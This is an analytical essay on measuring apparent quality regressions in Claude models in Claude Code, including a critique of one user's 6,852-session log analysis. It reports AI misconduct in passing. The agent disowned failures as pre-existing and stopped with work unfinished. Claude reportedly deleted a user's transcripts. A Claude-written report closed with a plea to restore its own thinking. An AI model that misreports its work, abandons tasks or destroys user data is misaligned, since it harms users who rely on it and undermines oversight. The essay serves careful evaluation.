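A *sequential* comparison measures the old model's turns from last month against the new model's turns from this month, so anything else that changed in between could explain the difference. Around the release of Opus 4.8, the client's handling of tool calls also changed. The Claude Code release of May 28 switched on streaming tool execution for everyone, including users with telemetry turned off, who may not have had it before. The next day Anthropic fixed a fault that altered Opus 4.8's thinking blocks (its recorded reasoning) and caused API errors. A user could have received both changes in the same week as the new model.

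A *concurrent* comparison uses both models in the same weeks, in the same client version and on similar tasks. A bad client release, a badly designed tool or a week of unusually long sessions then raises the failure counts for both models, so it affects the difference between their failure rates far less, or not at all. A small set of concurrent turns can therefore be more useful than a large archive from earlier months.

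Some differences besides the model remain even within one user's logs. A server fault can affect a single model, and Anthropic's status page listed several periods of elevated errors for Opus 4.8 between June 13 and 19. Users may also give harder work to the more capable model, unless they choose the model at random. In existing data, comparing turns at similar depths removes part of that difference.

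It is unclear from #64774 whether the user ran the models one after another or at the same time. The Opus 4.8 turns must date from the six days between May 28 and June 2. That is more than 1,600 turns a day, so the user was probably running several sessions or many subagents at once. If the user switched to Opus 4.8 at its release, most of the Opus 4.7 turns would predate the switch, making that comparison sequential. Sonnet 4.6 may have run alongside Opus 4.8, perhaps on simpler jobs. Until someone sorts the turns by date and client version, it is safer to treat the comparison with Opus 4.7 as sequential.

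Opus 4.8 came with a shorter system prompt, which would have confounded even a fully concurrent comparison. Adding Sonnet 4.6 as a second comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt, because Sonnet also kept the longer prompt.

### A fault in the pairing of model and client

Ronacher found a failure that depends on the combination of model and harness. Pi, a coding agent, has its own editing tool, which takes a list of replacements, each with an old and a new text. Opus 4.8 and the later Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that the tool doesn't have, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`, and Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models didn't do this. In the rejected calls he inspected, the old and new texts were correct to the last byte, and only the invented fields were wrong.

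The regression is real for Pi's users, but Claude Code drops unknown fields, so it would probably have run an edit with the same mistake and logged no error. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its newer models in Claude Code or something very like it. Training that rewards a model despite slightly malformed calls does little to correct them, and it may also fit the model too closely to Claude Code's own editing format. He presents this as a hypothesis, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic doesn't publish the model or the details of its training.

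The hypothesis doesn't explain #64774 very well, since those failures happened in Claude Code, where a model trained in that client should do best. Damaged markers and broken-off arguments are also a different problem from an extra field. But Pi's case shows that "the new model fails more often in this client" and "the new model is worse at calling tools" are separate claims, and #64774 supports only the first. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* similarly says of the reports it collects that nobody can tell from outside whether the model produces bad calls or the client mishandles the calls.

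Some other users had this problem with older models too. *Cluster 12 Tool Call Parsing Diagnostic* (2026), a troubleshooting page dated May 29, lists five reports of tool calls from Opus 4.7 that the harness couldn't parse. It sorts them into four patterns and attributes one of these to the harness's parser. The zero for Opus 4.7 in #64774 therefore applies only to one user's projects and tools.

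### What switching back adds

Several users said the errors stopped when they changed models. In issue #69237, from June 18, Opus 4.8 produced broken tool calls in a very long conversation with several screenshots, and the user reported that switching to Sonnet 4.6 solved the problem. ACE Blog recommends switching to an older model as the most reliable workaround. The Prompt Shelf says one user's failures had not occurred on Opus 4.7 with the same external tools connected. Neither page gives a count, and The Prompt Shelf links its issue numbers to the wrong repository.

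A *switch-back test* makes this kind of report stronger evidence. The user switches from the old model to the new one, back to the old one, and then to the new one again, without updating the client. A single rise in the failure rate could come from anything that changed that week. But if the failures stop with the old model and return with the new one, any other cause would have to come and go on the same schedule, which is much less likely.

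The rarer a failure was, the more clean turns are needed after a switch to show that the switch helped. yurukusa went back to Opus 4.7 because of high token use and saw the median number of output tokens return to normal. Every turn has a token count, so a change in token use shows up quickly. Parse failures at a rate of 1.51% take much longer to test, because 100 independent turns would all be clean 22% of the time even if switching back had changed nothing.

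The test goes faster if it starts from a session where the failure is already frequent. Ronacher couldn't reproduce Pi's problem with a fresh, one-step request, but when he continued another user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. At that rate, 14 attempts from the same starting point would all succeed less than 5% of the time. Rerunning one saved conversation also avoids the clustering problem, as long as the conclusion is limited to that conversation.

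Starting a new session with the old model is a poor switch-back test because it both changes the model and clears the conversation. According to The Prompt Shelf, a restart alone often ends the loop. Switching models within a conversation leaves the old model's correct calls in the history, and the new model may imitate them when it returns. Running each model on its own copy of the same saved session avoids both problems. The copies should also keep the same thinking blocks, since removing these from the history halved the failure rate in Ronacher's runs. Since November 4, 2026, Claude Code can drop the earlier thinking when a user resumes some older conversations.

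A session chosen because Opus 4.8 failed in it will make almost any other model look better. The five reports about Opus 4.7 suggest that it may have trouble with different conversations. A fair test would therefore also use Opus 4.8 to continue sessions in which Opus 4.7 produced malformed calls.

The same approach works when the user keeps the model fixed and changes the harness. When Ronacher turned on strict mode, which restricts what the model can write, the invented fields disappeared from his runs with Opus 4.8. A user whose only test was switching back to the older model would have blamed the new one, although a setting in the harness was enough to stop the failure.

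## Classifying failures in 6,852 Claude Code session files

An error message shows whether a tool call was malformed, but most of what users mean by "it got worse" produces no error message, so someone has to decide what counts as a failure. One of the most ambitious attempts by a single user to do this is issue #42796 on Claude Code's tracker, which Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, filed in April 2026. The full text is also on GitHub under the account benvanik. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) covers 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, from January 30 to April 1, 2026. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, attributes the analysis to Laurenzo, but the GitHub account belongs to Ben Vanik, who said on the forum Hacker News that he was the author.

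The sessions come from four projects. Three are parts of IREE, an open-source compiler for machine-learning models, and the fourth is Bureau, a system in which many agents work together. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report from its own logs, at Vanik's request. The report's main thesis is that Anthropic had reduced how much the model thinks. The counts are supposed to establish whether failures became more common, which is a separate question.

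### Unread edits and user interrupts

For each edit, the analysis checks whether the model had read the file in its "recent tool history". Between January 30 and February 12, which Vanik calls the good period, 72 edits (6.2%) had no such read. From March 8 to 23, the degraded period, 5,028 edits (33.7%) had none. This is a sensible measure because an agent that edits code it hasn't looked at can easily break the surrounding code, and the log contains both the reads and the edits.

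The count is hard to interpret because the report doesn't say how long the window for a "recent" read is. If it were 20 tool calls, and a model read a file once and edited it throughout the next 50 calls, the later edits would count as unread even though the file's contents were still in the model's context. Longer stretches of editing would then raise the count even if the model were just as careful. Subagents could also raise the count. They made 26% of the requests in March, and Vanik used them for research, among other things. A subagent's reads go into its own session file, so if the analysis searched each session file separately, an edit that relied on a subagent's research would count as unread.

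Interrupts are easier to identify because Claude Code leaves a fixed marker in the transcript when the user presses Escape to stop the model. They rose from 0.9 per 1,000 tool calls in the good period to 5.9 in the degraded period and 11.4 between March 24 and April 1. But users have to be watching a session to interrupt it. In the good period, Vanik's sessions often ran on their own for more than 30 minutes. After March 8 he stopped running many sessions at once and went back to supervising one, so he would have caught more mistakes per tool call even if the model's error rate had not risen.

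Other counts rely on the model's prose. Self-corrections such as "oh wait" and "let me reconsider" went from 8.2 per 1,000 tool calls in the good period to 21.0 in the degraded one. Claude reports a rate for these phrases in every period, which makes the comparison much fairer, but because the rate is per tool call, a model that writes more commentary between calls will score higher. Admissions of error ("I rushed this") rose from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.5. The model may have made more errors or admitted more of them, or Vanik may have challenged it more often.

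The report also counts Vanik's own words. His rate of using "simplest", usually to complain about lazy fixes, rose 642%. Based on the word totals, he used it 4 times before March 8 and 19 times after.

### The stop hook

A *hook* is a script that Claude Code runs at a set point in a session. Vanik wrote one that runs when the model ends its turn. It searches the model's last message for phrases such as "not caused by my", "good stopping point" and "should I continue". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and sends a rebuke such as "Sessions are unlimited. You are a machine. Continue working." According to the report, this happened 173 times in 17 days after March 8 and never before.

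The zero for the good period is probably the weakest figure in the report. Anthropic's documentation explains that hooks run live during a session, so a hook can't count anything that happened before it was installed. Vanik added each phrase after a particular incident and says he didn't need the hook in the good period, so it was very unlikely to be running then. Confirming the zero would require searching the old transcripts for the same phrases, and the report doesn't describe such a search. The published script doesn't keep a log, so the 173 may come from searching the transcripts for the hook's correction messages, which can't appear in a session that ran without it.

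Another table in the report shows that the model was already disowning failures before March 8. Vanik had to correct it for this 6 times before that date and 13 times after. The rate rose more than the count, because he wrote 7,348 prompts in the five weeks before March 8 and 3,975 in the three and a half weeks after. If the six earlier corrections all fall within those five weeks, the rate went from about 0.8 to 3.3 per 1,000 prompts. The hook may also have made some corrections unnecessary in March. A fourfold rise from a low base would be a real deterioration, but it doesn't support the claim that the model never did this before.

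The hook totals don't agree. The five categories add up to 149. The daily counts add up to 176, although they cover only the IREE projects and should come to no more than 173. They also stop on March 25, while the transcripts continue to April 1. Nobody probably counted the last week, because the failures are unlikely to have stopped just as the interrupt rate reached its highest level.

A match isn't necessarily a failure. The published script looks for 49 patterns anywhere in a message, so "known issue" matches "this fixes the known issue in the driver", and "getting long" matches a remark about a function. The sentence "nothing here is pre-existing" would trigger the hook, although it follows Vanik's project rules. Some test failures in a large codebase also predate the agent's changes, so calling them pre-existing can be accurate.

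The script also misses some failures because it checks only the last message of a turn and, after one rebuke, lets the model stop without a second check. It classifies each message by the first pattern that matches. The phrases for disowning a failure come first in the list, so a message that disowns a bug and also asks for permission to continue counts only as disowning. That category is the largest, with 73 cases, and the order of the list probably explains part of its lead.

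Finally, the hook changed the sessions it measured. Whenever it fired, the model kept working and made more tool calls, so rates per tool call from sessions with the hook are not quite comparable with those from sessions without it.

### A base period of about 1,160 edits

The report gives percentages for most measures but few denominators, some of which can be calculated from the published figures. If 72 unread edits are 6.2% of all edits, the good period contained about 72/0.062 ≈ 1,160 edits. Edits made up 7.1% of tool calls in that period, which gives about 1,160/0.071 ≈ 16,000 tool calls. The same calculation works for the next two periods, and subtracting all three results from the total of 234,760 tool calls gives the number for the last period.

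| Period (2026) | Unread edits | All edits (derived) | Tool calls (derived) | Interrupts per 1,000 calls | Interrupts (derived) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan 30 – Feb 12 | 72 (6.2%) | 1,160 | 16,000 | 0.9 | 15 |
| Feb 13 – Mar 7 | 3,476 (24.2%) | 14,400 | 109,000 | 1.9 | 210 |
| Mar 8 – Mar 23 | 5,028 (33.7%) | 14,900 | 97,000 | 5.9 | 570 |
| Mar 24 – Apr 1 | – | – | 13,000 | 11.4 | 145 |

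The agent made about 83 edits a day in the good period and 930 a day in the degraded one. The reported twelvefold rise in interrupts has a baseline of roughly 15 cases, and the rate of 0.1 for admitted errors corresponds to one or two cases.

Chance is still a poor explanation for the rise in unread edits. If the 1,160 edits in the base period were independent, the 95% interval around 6.2% would extend 1.4 points to each side. Clustering with a design effect of 10 would widen that to 4.4 points, putting the upper end at 10.6%, still far below the later rate of 33.7%. Interrupts also rose when measured per prompt, from about 3 per 100 prompts before March 8 to about 18 after it. These rates are rough because the prompts and tool calls may not cover exactly the same projects. The base period is too small to show whether its 1,160 edits came from the same kind of work as the later ones.

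The work in February and March probably wasn't comparable. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two IREE subsystems. In March, he ran 5 to 10 or more at a time across ten projects, of which Bureau accounted for the most requests. He reports 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March. He attributes part of this 80-fold increase to the larger operation and part to effort wasted because the model was worse.

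The February figure can't be complete, because Vanik sent 5,608 prompts that month and each prompt needs at least one request. In the public TraceLab data, SyFI reports 305,445 model calls for 47,675 prompts to Claude Code, or 6.4 per prompt. At that rate, his February prompts would have produced about 36,000 requests, and the increase in March would be roughly threefold. The report marks January's figures as incomplete, but not February's. If the requests are missing because transcripts are missing, the 1,160 edits are only part of what the agent did in those two weeks, and may not be typical.

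*Standardising* separates a change in the agent from a change in the workload. The analyst sorts the edits into groups by project and type of task, calculates the failure rate r in each group, and averages these rates with the same weights w for both periods:

standardised rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

The weights add up to 1 and are usually each group's share of the exposure in the earlier period. In this invented example, the agent behaves in exactly the same way before and after an update:

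| Type of work | Unread edits, before and after | Share of edits before | Share of edits after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One supervised session | 4% | 94% | 18% |
| Many sessions with subagents | 40% | 6% | 82% |
| Overall rate of unread edits | | 6.2% | 33.5% |

The overall rate rises almost as much as Vanik's did, only because the work changed. If both periods use the earlier weights, the standardised rate is 6.2% in each. A tenfold gap between the two types of work is extreme, so the change in workload probably doesn't explain Vanik's whole rise. It could easily explain some of it, but the published totals don't show how much.

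Vanik could find out from his transcripts. The fairest comparison would include only the subsystems he worked on in both months and only the main agent's sessions, divided into broad types of task such as debugging and new features. He would have to leave out Bureau if it has no edits in the good period, because it would have no rate to weight. Finer groups would soon have too little data. With ten equal groups, each would have 116 edits from the good period, including about seven unread edits.

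The TraceLab data allow a partial check against other people's logs. They include 46 Claude Code users over the same months and record which tools ran and how often, so anyone can calculate reads per edit for those users. The data can't be used to count unread edits or matching phrases, because SyFI removes file paths and message text to protect contributors.

### Classifying without knowing the date

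Vanik based his phrase list on failures that annoyed him, most of which presumably happened in March. An analyst can avoid this bias by writing the definition before counting anything. "The agent ends its turn with requested work unfinished, although nothing prevents it from continuing" would cover most of what the hook is meant to catch. The definition also needs rules for borderline cases, such as when the user asked only for a plan. A few transcripts from each period are enough to draft these rules, and the final count should exclude those transcripts.

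The analyst then draws turns at random from both periods, shuffles them together and gives them to a reviewer who doesn't know which period each one comes from. Researchers call this *blind coding*, where coding means sorting text into categories. The analyst has to remove more than the dates, model names and client versions, because other details also reveal the period. The model's thinking is readable in the early transcripts and missing from the later ones, the hook's messages appear only where the hook was running, and some projects barely existed before March. Asking reviewers to guess the period of each turn at the end tests the blinding, which has failed if their guesses are much better than chance.

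A model classifying the failures needs the same precautions. It should get one excerpt at a time, with the definition and no hint that anyone suspects a decline. The model that wrote Vanik's report had the opposite instructions, or at least had been given the full story, since the report ends with a plea from Claude to have its ability to think restored.

Two reviewers should classify part of the sample independently. For rare failures, the share of excerpts on which they agree is misleading, because two people who each flag 2% of the excerpts at random will agree 96% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

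κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected from chance. Suppose two reviewers read 200 excerpts. They both flag the same 6, each flags another 3 that the other doesn't, and they agree that 188 are fine. They agree on 97% of the excerpts, but chance alone would produce 91.4% agreement, so kappa is only 0.65. They dispute as many excerpts as they both flag, so the definition of a failure needs more work before anyone applies it to thousands of turns.

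### Correcting for missed failures and false matches

Nobody can read 234,760 tool calls, so most of the counting will fall to a phrase list or a model. Two numbers describe how well such a classifier works. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of real failures that it flags. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of clean turns that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true failure rate, the observed rate q consists of real failures that the classifier caught and clean turns that it flagged by mistake:

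q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose that 2% of turns contain a failure before and after an update, and that the phrase list never flags a clean turn. The list was built from incidents with the new model, so it catches 80% of that model's failures. The old model made the same mistakes but worded them differently, so the list catches only 40% of them. The observed failure rate is 0.8% before the update and 1.6% after it, so it appears to double even though only the wording changed. Dividing 0.8% by 0.4 and 1.6% by 0.8 gives the true rate of 2% in both cases.

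If the hook wasn't running before March 8, it would have counted zero failures whatever the true failure rate was, and the correction can't recover that rate. The hook's sensitivity in that period would have been 0 and its specificity 1, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Because clean turns vastly outnumber failures, even a low rate of false matches can distort the measured failure rate. If the phrase list wrongly flags 1% of clean turns and catches 40% of real failures, a true failure rate of 2% produces an observed rate of 1.78%, and more than half of the flagged turns are clean. The corrected rate is also very sensitive to the estimate of specificity, the share of clean turns that the list leaves unflagged. With the correct value of 99%, the formula returns 2.0%. With 98.5% it returns 0.7%, and with 99.5% it returns 3.2%.

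Sensitivity is harder to estimate than specificity because it depends on failures that the phrase list didn't find. Suppose that the new model produced 10,000 turns, 200 of them with a failure, and that the list flagged 160 of those failures and no other turns. The other 40 failures are among the 9,840 unflagged turns. A reviewer who reads 500 of these at random will find about two. Two in 500 is compatible with about 5 to 140 missed failures, so the sensitivity could be as high as 97% or as low as 53%. Reading more unflagged turns narrows this range, and it narrows faster if the reviewer focuses on sessions that seem most likely to contain failures, as long as the analyst weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

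Both numbers have to be estimated separately for each period. Using a single estimate from March transcripts for both periods would leave in the error that the correction is meant to remove.

### Transcripts that no longer exist

Vanik's good period begins on January 30 because most of his January transcripts are gone. He says Claude deleted them and that they contained much of his work. He remembers January as normal, and it was the busiest of the three months, with 7,373 prompts. It would therefore have been the best baseline, but he used the earliest two weeks that survived instead.

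Claude Code's automatic deletion after 30 days (Vanik gave the limit as 20) affects far more users. Content missing from a surviving transcript can mislead an analysis as badly as a missing transcript. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, replying to the report on Hacker News as bcherny, warned that local transcripts don't contain the raw thinking when thinking is hidden, and that Claude may have wrongly concluded from this that no thinking took place.

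Some sessions never had a transcript. In version 2.1.170, released in June 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that had stopped Claude Code from saving sessions started from the terminal inside the editor VS Code, or from any shell that had inherited Claude Code's environment variables (settings that one program passes to the programs it starts). An agent that launches another agent may well create such a shell, so multi-agent systems like Bureau would be at particular risk. The release notes don't say when the bug began, so it may or may not have affected Vanik's data.

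Users needed the same release to access Fable 5, so transcripts from after the switch to Fable may include a type of session that is missing from the earlier ones. If editor sessions fail more often than others, the measured failure rate will rise at the version boundary only because the log became more complete.

Anthropic has since made such losses harder to overlook. According to Anthropic, in July 2026 version 2.1.205 added a rule that blocks tampering with transcript files in auto mode, in which Claude works with fewer requests for permission. Version 2.1.217 added warnings for transcripts that the client had previously lost silently, either because a write failed (on a full disk, for example) or because an inherited variable had switched saving off.

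The prompt history, a separate file, can show how many transcripts are missing. Suppose it lists 200 sessions from before an update, and 150 of them still have a transcript. If 3 of those 150 failed, the failure rate among the surviving transcripts is 2%. The true rate is 1.5% if none of the missing sessions failed and 26.5% if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but if 25% of the sessions are missing before the update and almost none after it, the analyst should at least check whether the missing ones came from a particular project or way of starting the agent.

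### What Anthropic can count in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, so it doesn't depend on which files remain on one user's disk. The sessions date from October 2025 to April 2026, a period that includes all of Vanik's data.

A model classified each transcript by whether the user had succeeded, partially succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. Other classifiers rated the evidence for success and for failure. A session counted as a *verified success* only if the model classified it as successful and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation.

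The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Among users whom the classifier rated as having at least intermediate expertise, 28% to 33% of sessions were verified successes, and 91% to 92% were at least partial successes. Some of the gap comes from sessions that went well but left no proof. If users began to commit their work more often after an update, the verified success rate would rise even if the agent were no better.

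Anthropic suspects a similar effect in its own data. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, possibly because they are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. If so, the classifier would detect a larger share of their successes. A new model with a different tone could also change the measured rates by drawing more thanks or more complaints from users for the same quality of work.

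The checks on these classifiers are limited. More than 90% of the sessions that a classifier labelled as writing or changing code also had code changes in the *telemetry*, the usage data that Claude Code records automatically. But this tests the type of work, not its success, and it doesn't show how many coding sessions received another label. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model "on the majority of sessions", but they could still disagree on many, and both models can make the same mistake. Human labels might not resolve this, because many sessions are too long and complex for people to judge reliably.

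A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of error. Suppose 1% of sessions contain a certain failure, and the classifier catches 80% of the old model's failures and 90% of the new one's. The observed rate rises from 0.8% to 0.9%, although the true rate stayed the same. Nobody would notice this difference in a sample of 400 sessions, but if a vendor compares 200,000 sessions on each side of the update, it is more than three standard errors and would easily pass a significance test.

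The size of the sample does help account for changes in workload, which were large across all users. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software grew from 14% to 21%. Anthropic therefore matched sessions by type of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation when it compared users with different levels of expertise. A single user's 1,160 edits would be far too few to match this way.

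Success rates in sessions that produced code rose over the seven months, for people in software jobs and for everyone else. This doesn't fit a general collapse in March. It is weaker evidence against Vanik's complaint, because a typical session in the study had about four prompts, while his agents made hundreds of tool calls at a stretch. A decline in very long sessions could fail to show up in the average. The study also excludes non-interactive use and doesn't report success by client version.

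Anthropic's main advantage in judging an update is that it can see the sessions nobody complained about, including those of people who used the old and new versions in the same week. Even so, Anthropic said that early reports of the faults behind that spring's complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and that its internal tests didn't reproduce the problems at first.

Anthropic doesn't know whether anyone kept the code after a session ended, but users can see what happened to it. Vanik's repositories contain that information for both February and March. He could count how many of the agent's changes from each month he reverted or rewrote within a fixed number of weeks. That count wouldn't depend on the agent's wording, and the commit history remains after Claude Code deletes the transcripts.

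## Matching the decline to the dates of known changes

benvanik's counts changed between February and the end of March 2026, but they don't show why. Estimating when the change began and comparing that date with the dates of known changes can help narrow down the causes. benvanik puts the boundary at March 8, because somebody had reported a drop in quality that day and it was the first day Claude Code hid more than half of the model's thinking. benvanik then describes the hiding of thinking as correlating "precisely" with the decline. But the match can't be evidence that the two coincide, because benvanik chose the date partly based on when thinking was hidden.

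### What changed between February and April 2026

| Date (2026) | Change | Likely trace in a transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feb 5 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 | New model name on each response |
| Feb 9 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default | Some turns without any thinking |
| Mar 3 or 4 to Apr 7 | Default effort drops from high to medium | Less thinking per turn, but no effort label |
| Mar 5 to 12 | Claude Code stops showing the model's thinking | Empty thinking blocks |
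| Mar 6 to 8 | Most cache entries start to expire after 5 minutes instead of an hour | Tokens move from one cache counter to another |
| Mar 26 to Apr 10 | A bug discards earlier thinking after an idle hour | Cache misses on every turn after a long pause |
| Apr 16 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 | New model name on each response |
| Apr 16 to 20 | The system prompt demands brevity | Less text between tool calls |

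With adaptive thinking, the model decides on each turn how long to think, instead of working within a fixed budget. Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, says adaptive thinking became the default on February 9 and the default effort was lowered on March 3. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) and its April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, both date the lower effort to March 4, and the *Changelog* limits it to Max and Team subscribers. The postmortem dates the reversal to April 7, but arknill, who checked the postmortem against the changelog, found that Pro subscribers and Max subscribers such as Vanik had to wait until April 21.

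The caching bug came from a change Anthropic made on March 26 to save money and time when users resumed idle sessions. Claude Code caches a conversation so that the servers don't have to process all of it again on every turn. The cache entry expires by the time a session has been idle for an hour, so Anthropic began clearing old thinking from sessions idle for longer than that. The client should have done this once per pause, but it did so on every later turn, and the model kept losing its reasons for earlier edits and tool calls. Each request also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

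The brevity instruction set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. It should appear in transcripts as a sudden drop in the median number of words between tool calls.

According to arknill, neither the caching bug nor the brevity instruction ever appeared in the changelog. A user who looked for suspects in the release notes in early April would have missed the bug entirely. The notes also contain many changes that nobody suspected. Between February 18 and March 12, Anthropic released 21 versions on 15 different days, and several of them could have affected Vanik's counts:

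- On February 18, an error in one file edit stopped cancelling the other edits in the same batch.
- On March 6, Anthropic fixed a problem with the formatting of tool descriptions that could make the model stop early.
- On March 10, a failed file read stopped cancelling the other calls in its batch, and agents working in a team began to use the same model as their leader.

### The weekly ratio of reads to edits

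The report's most detailed behavioural series is the number of file reads per file edit. A high ratio suggests that the model studies the code before changing it.

| Week starting | Reads per edit | Known changes that week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan 26 | 21.8 | |
| Feb 2 | 6.3 | Opus 4.6 |
| Feb 9 | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking |
| Feb 16 | 2.8 | |
| Feb 23 | 3.2 | |
| Mar 2 | 2.5 | Effort, hidden thinking, cache lifetime |
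| Mar 9 | 2.2 | Hidden thinking reaches 100% |
| Mar 16 | 1.7 | |
| Mar 23 | 2.0 | Caching bug |
| Mar 30 | 1.6 | |

The steepest fall, from 21.8 to 6.3, came before every change in the list except possibly the release of Opus 4.6. The ratio only fell from 2.5 to 2.2 across Vanik's boundary, which is the last day of the week of March 2. This timing fits Vanik's introduction to the report, where he says February "started sliding", better than it fits his boundary.

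The 21.8 is an unreliable starting point, however, because the data begin on Friday, January 30, so the first "week" is only three days long. For the whole good period, January 30 to February 12, the ratio was 6.6. Given ratios of 6.3 and 5.2 in the later weeks, those three days can account for only about 2% to 8% of the period's roughly 1,160 edits, or between 20 and 100, assuming that February 9 to 12 resembled the rest of that week. With so few edits, one or two sessions spent mostly on reading could have produced the high ratio.

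The good period also includes six days before the release of Opus 4.6, when Vanik must have been using an older model, and eight days after it. If he switched at once, the baseline mixes two models, and part of the decline may be a difference between them. The transcripts record the model on every response, so separating the two would be easy, but the report doesn't split any of its counts by model. Counting only Opus 4.6 responses, starting on February 5, would avoid mixing the models.

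### Estimating the date from the data

The simplest way to estimate a changepoint is to try every possible date. For each date, the analyst averages the weekly values before it and those after it, then adds up the squared distances between the values and their respective averages. The date with the smallest total fits best. Ratios are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale, where a fall from 20 to 10 counts as much as a fall from 4 to 2.

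The next table does this for Vanik's series, with and without the first weekend. The last row shows the fit of a steady percentage decline with no break.

| Break before the week of | Squared error, all ten weeks | Squared error, without the first weekend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feb 2 | 1.80 | – |
| Feb 9 | 1.79 | 1.02 |
| Feb 16 | 1.60 | 0.41 |
| Feb 23 | 2.55 | 0.69 |
| Mar 2 | 2.79 | 0.58 |
| Mar 9 | 3.30 | 0.72 |
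| Mar 16 | 3.85 | 0.91 |
| Mar 23 | 4.66 | 1.33 |
| Mar 30 | 5.05 | 1.47 |
| No break, steady decline | 1.27 | 0.23 |

The best single break falls in mid-February in both columns, but neighbouring dates may fit almost as well, so the analyst should report those too. With about ten observations, a rough rule is to keep every date whose error is no more than 50% above the smallest. This leaves February 2, 9 and 16 when all ten weeks are included, and February 16 and March 2 when the first weekend is left out. Vanik's boundary, the row for March 9, is in neither set.

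The last row matters more than the choice between these dates, because a steady decline fits better than any single break, even with fewer estimated numbers. Excluding the first weekend, the ratio fell by about 15% a week throughout. That pattern is hard to attribute to one update, and a gradual change in workload, which Vanik had, would explain it at least as well.

### Separating a step from a trend

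An *interrupted time series* allows for a rate that was already rising or falling. It estimates the trend before the change and tests whether the later values depart from it. For weekly failure counts, the usual model is

log(expected failures in week t) = log(exposure in week t) + a + b × t + c × after + d × (weeks since the change)

Here a sets the level and b the trend before the change. The variable "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, so c is the step at the change. The last term is also 0 before the change, and its coefficient d is the change in trend. The log of the exposure is an *offset*, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the number of sessions doubles the expected number of failures. A step of c multiplies the failure rate by eᶜ, so c = 0.69 means the rate doubled at the change.

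The same model works for reads per edit, with reads as the count and edits as the exposure. Vanik published ratios but no weekly counts, so a fit to his series has to weight every week equally. In a fit that leaves out the first weekend and puts the change at March 8, the ratio fell by about 21% a week before that date and 8% a week after it, with an estimated step up of 4% at the date itself. With nine points, the 95% interval for the step runs from a 42% fall to an 88% rise, so a moderate drop on March 8 remains possible. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other.

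*Placebo dates* are dates on which nothing relevant is known to have changed. The analyst repeats the calculation for them to see whether the suspected date stands out. If many of them produce a step as large as the one at the suspected date, that step is weak evidence. In Vanik's series, a break before the week of February 23 gives a rise of 27%, and one before the week of March 16 gives a rise of 1%. In this part of the series, only the February 16 week boundary has a clear drop beyond the trend, of about 32%. Only two weeks come before it, too few to tell a trend from noise, and no change in the first table falls on that date.

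Daily counts would allow a much better test. If only two of 60 placebo dates matched the drop, it would be fairly unusual. Vanik has the transcripts to run this test, for other measures as well. Interrupts jumped in March, though he was also supervising his sessions more closely by then. Self-corrections rose more evenly over his four periods, from 8.2 per 1,000 tool calls to 15.9, 21.0 and 26.6.

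### Thinking depth from signature lengths

The report's main argument concerns thinking, not file reads. Each thinking block in a transcript has a *signature*, a string of characters that stays in the file when the thinking itself is hidden. In 7,146 blocks that had both, the length of the signature and the length of the visible thinking had a correlation of 0.971. On a scale where 1 is a perfect straight line, this is very high. benvanik therefore uses the signatures to estimate how much the model thought after the text disappeared:

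| Period (2026) | Estimated median thinking | Compared with the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan 30 – Feb 8 | 2,200 characters | – |
| Late February | 720 characters | –67% |
| Mar 1 – 5 | 560 characters | –75% |
| From Mar 12 | 600 characters | –73% |

The first drop is the strongest match between a measurement and a date in the dispute, since adaptive thinking became the default on February 9, the day after the baseline ends. The thinking was still visible in February, so anyone with the files could measure it directly instead of relying on signatures. But the baseline again includes days before Opus 4.6, so the drop could also reflect the new model.

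Most of the reduction in the model's thinking had happened by the end of February. The estimate changed little after that, even when the default effort was lowered on March 4 and when thinking was hidden. Other figures in the report show a similar pattern. After March 8, the median rose from 553 to 589 characters during working hours and fell from 607 to 485 outside them.

The estimates after March 12 assume that the relationship between signature length and thinking length stayed the same when the thinking was hidden. It may have changed, and nobody can check from these files because all the paired blocks come from before that date. The published figures also imply that the report divided every signature length by about 2.65, which assumes that the line relating the two lengths passes through zero. A high correlation doesn't show that. If every signature has a fixed part, this division overstates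 short thinking more than long thinking, and the true drop would be larger than reported. A user could recalibrate by turning on `showThinkingSummaries` for a few sessions, but the text it brings back is a summary, so the calibration would measure the length of the summary and not of the model's full reasoning.

Vanik also suspects that Anthropic reduced thinking when its servers were busy, because the highest hourly median signature length was 2.6 times the lowest before March 8 and 8.8 times the lowest afterwards. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an account of the dispute by the developer of another set of tools for Claude Code, repeats the 8.8 figure as a sign that thinking had come to depend on server load. But the highest median comes from 1 a.m., an hour with only 13 thinking blocks in Vanik's logs. Without that hour and the 50 blocks from 6 a.m., the ratio is again 2.6.

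### Cherny's two replies and Vanik's objection

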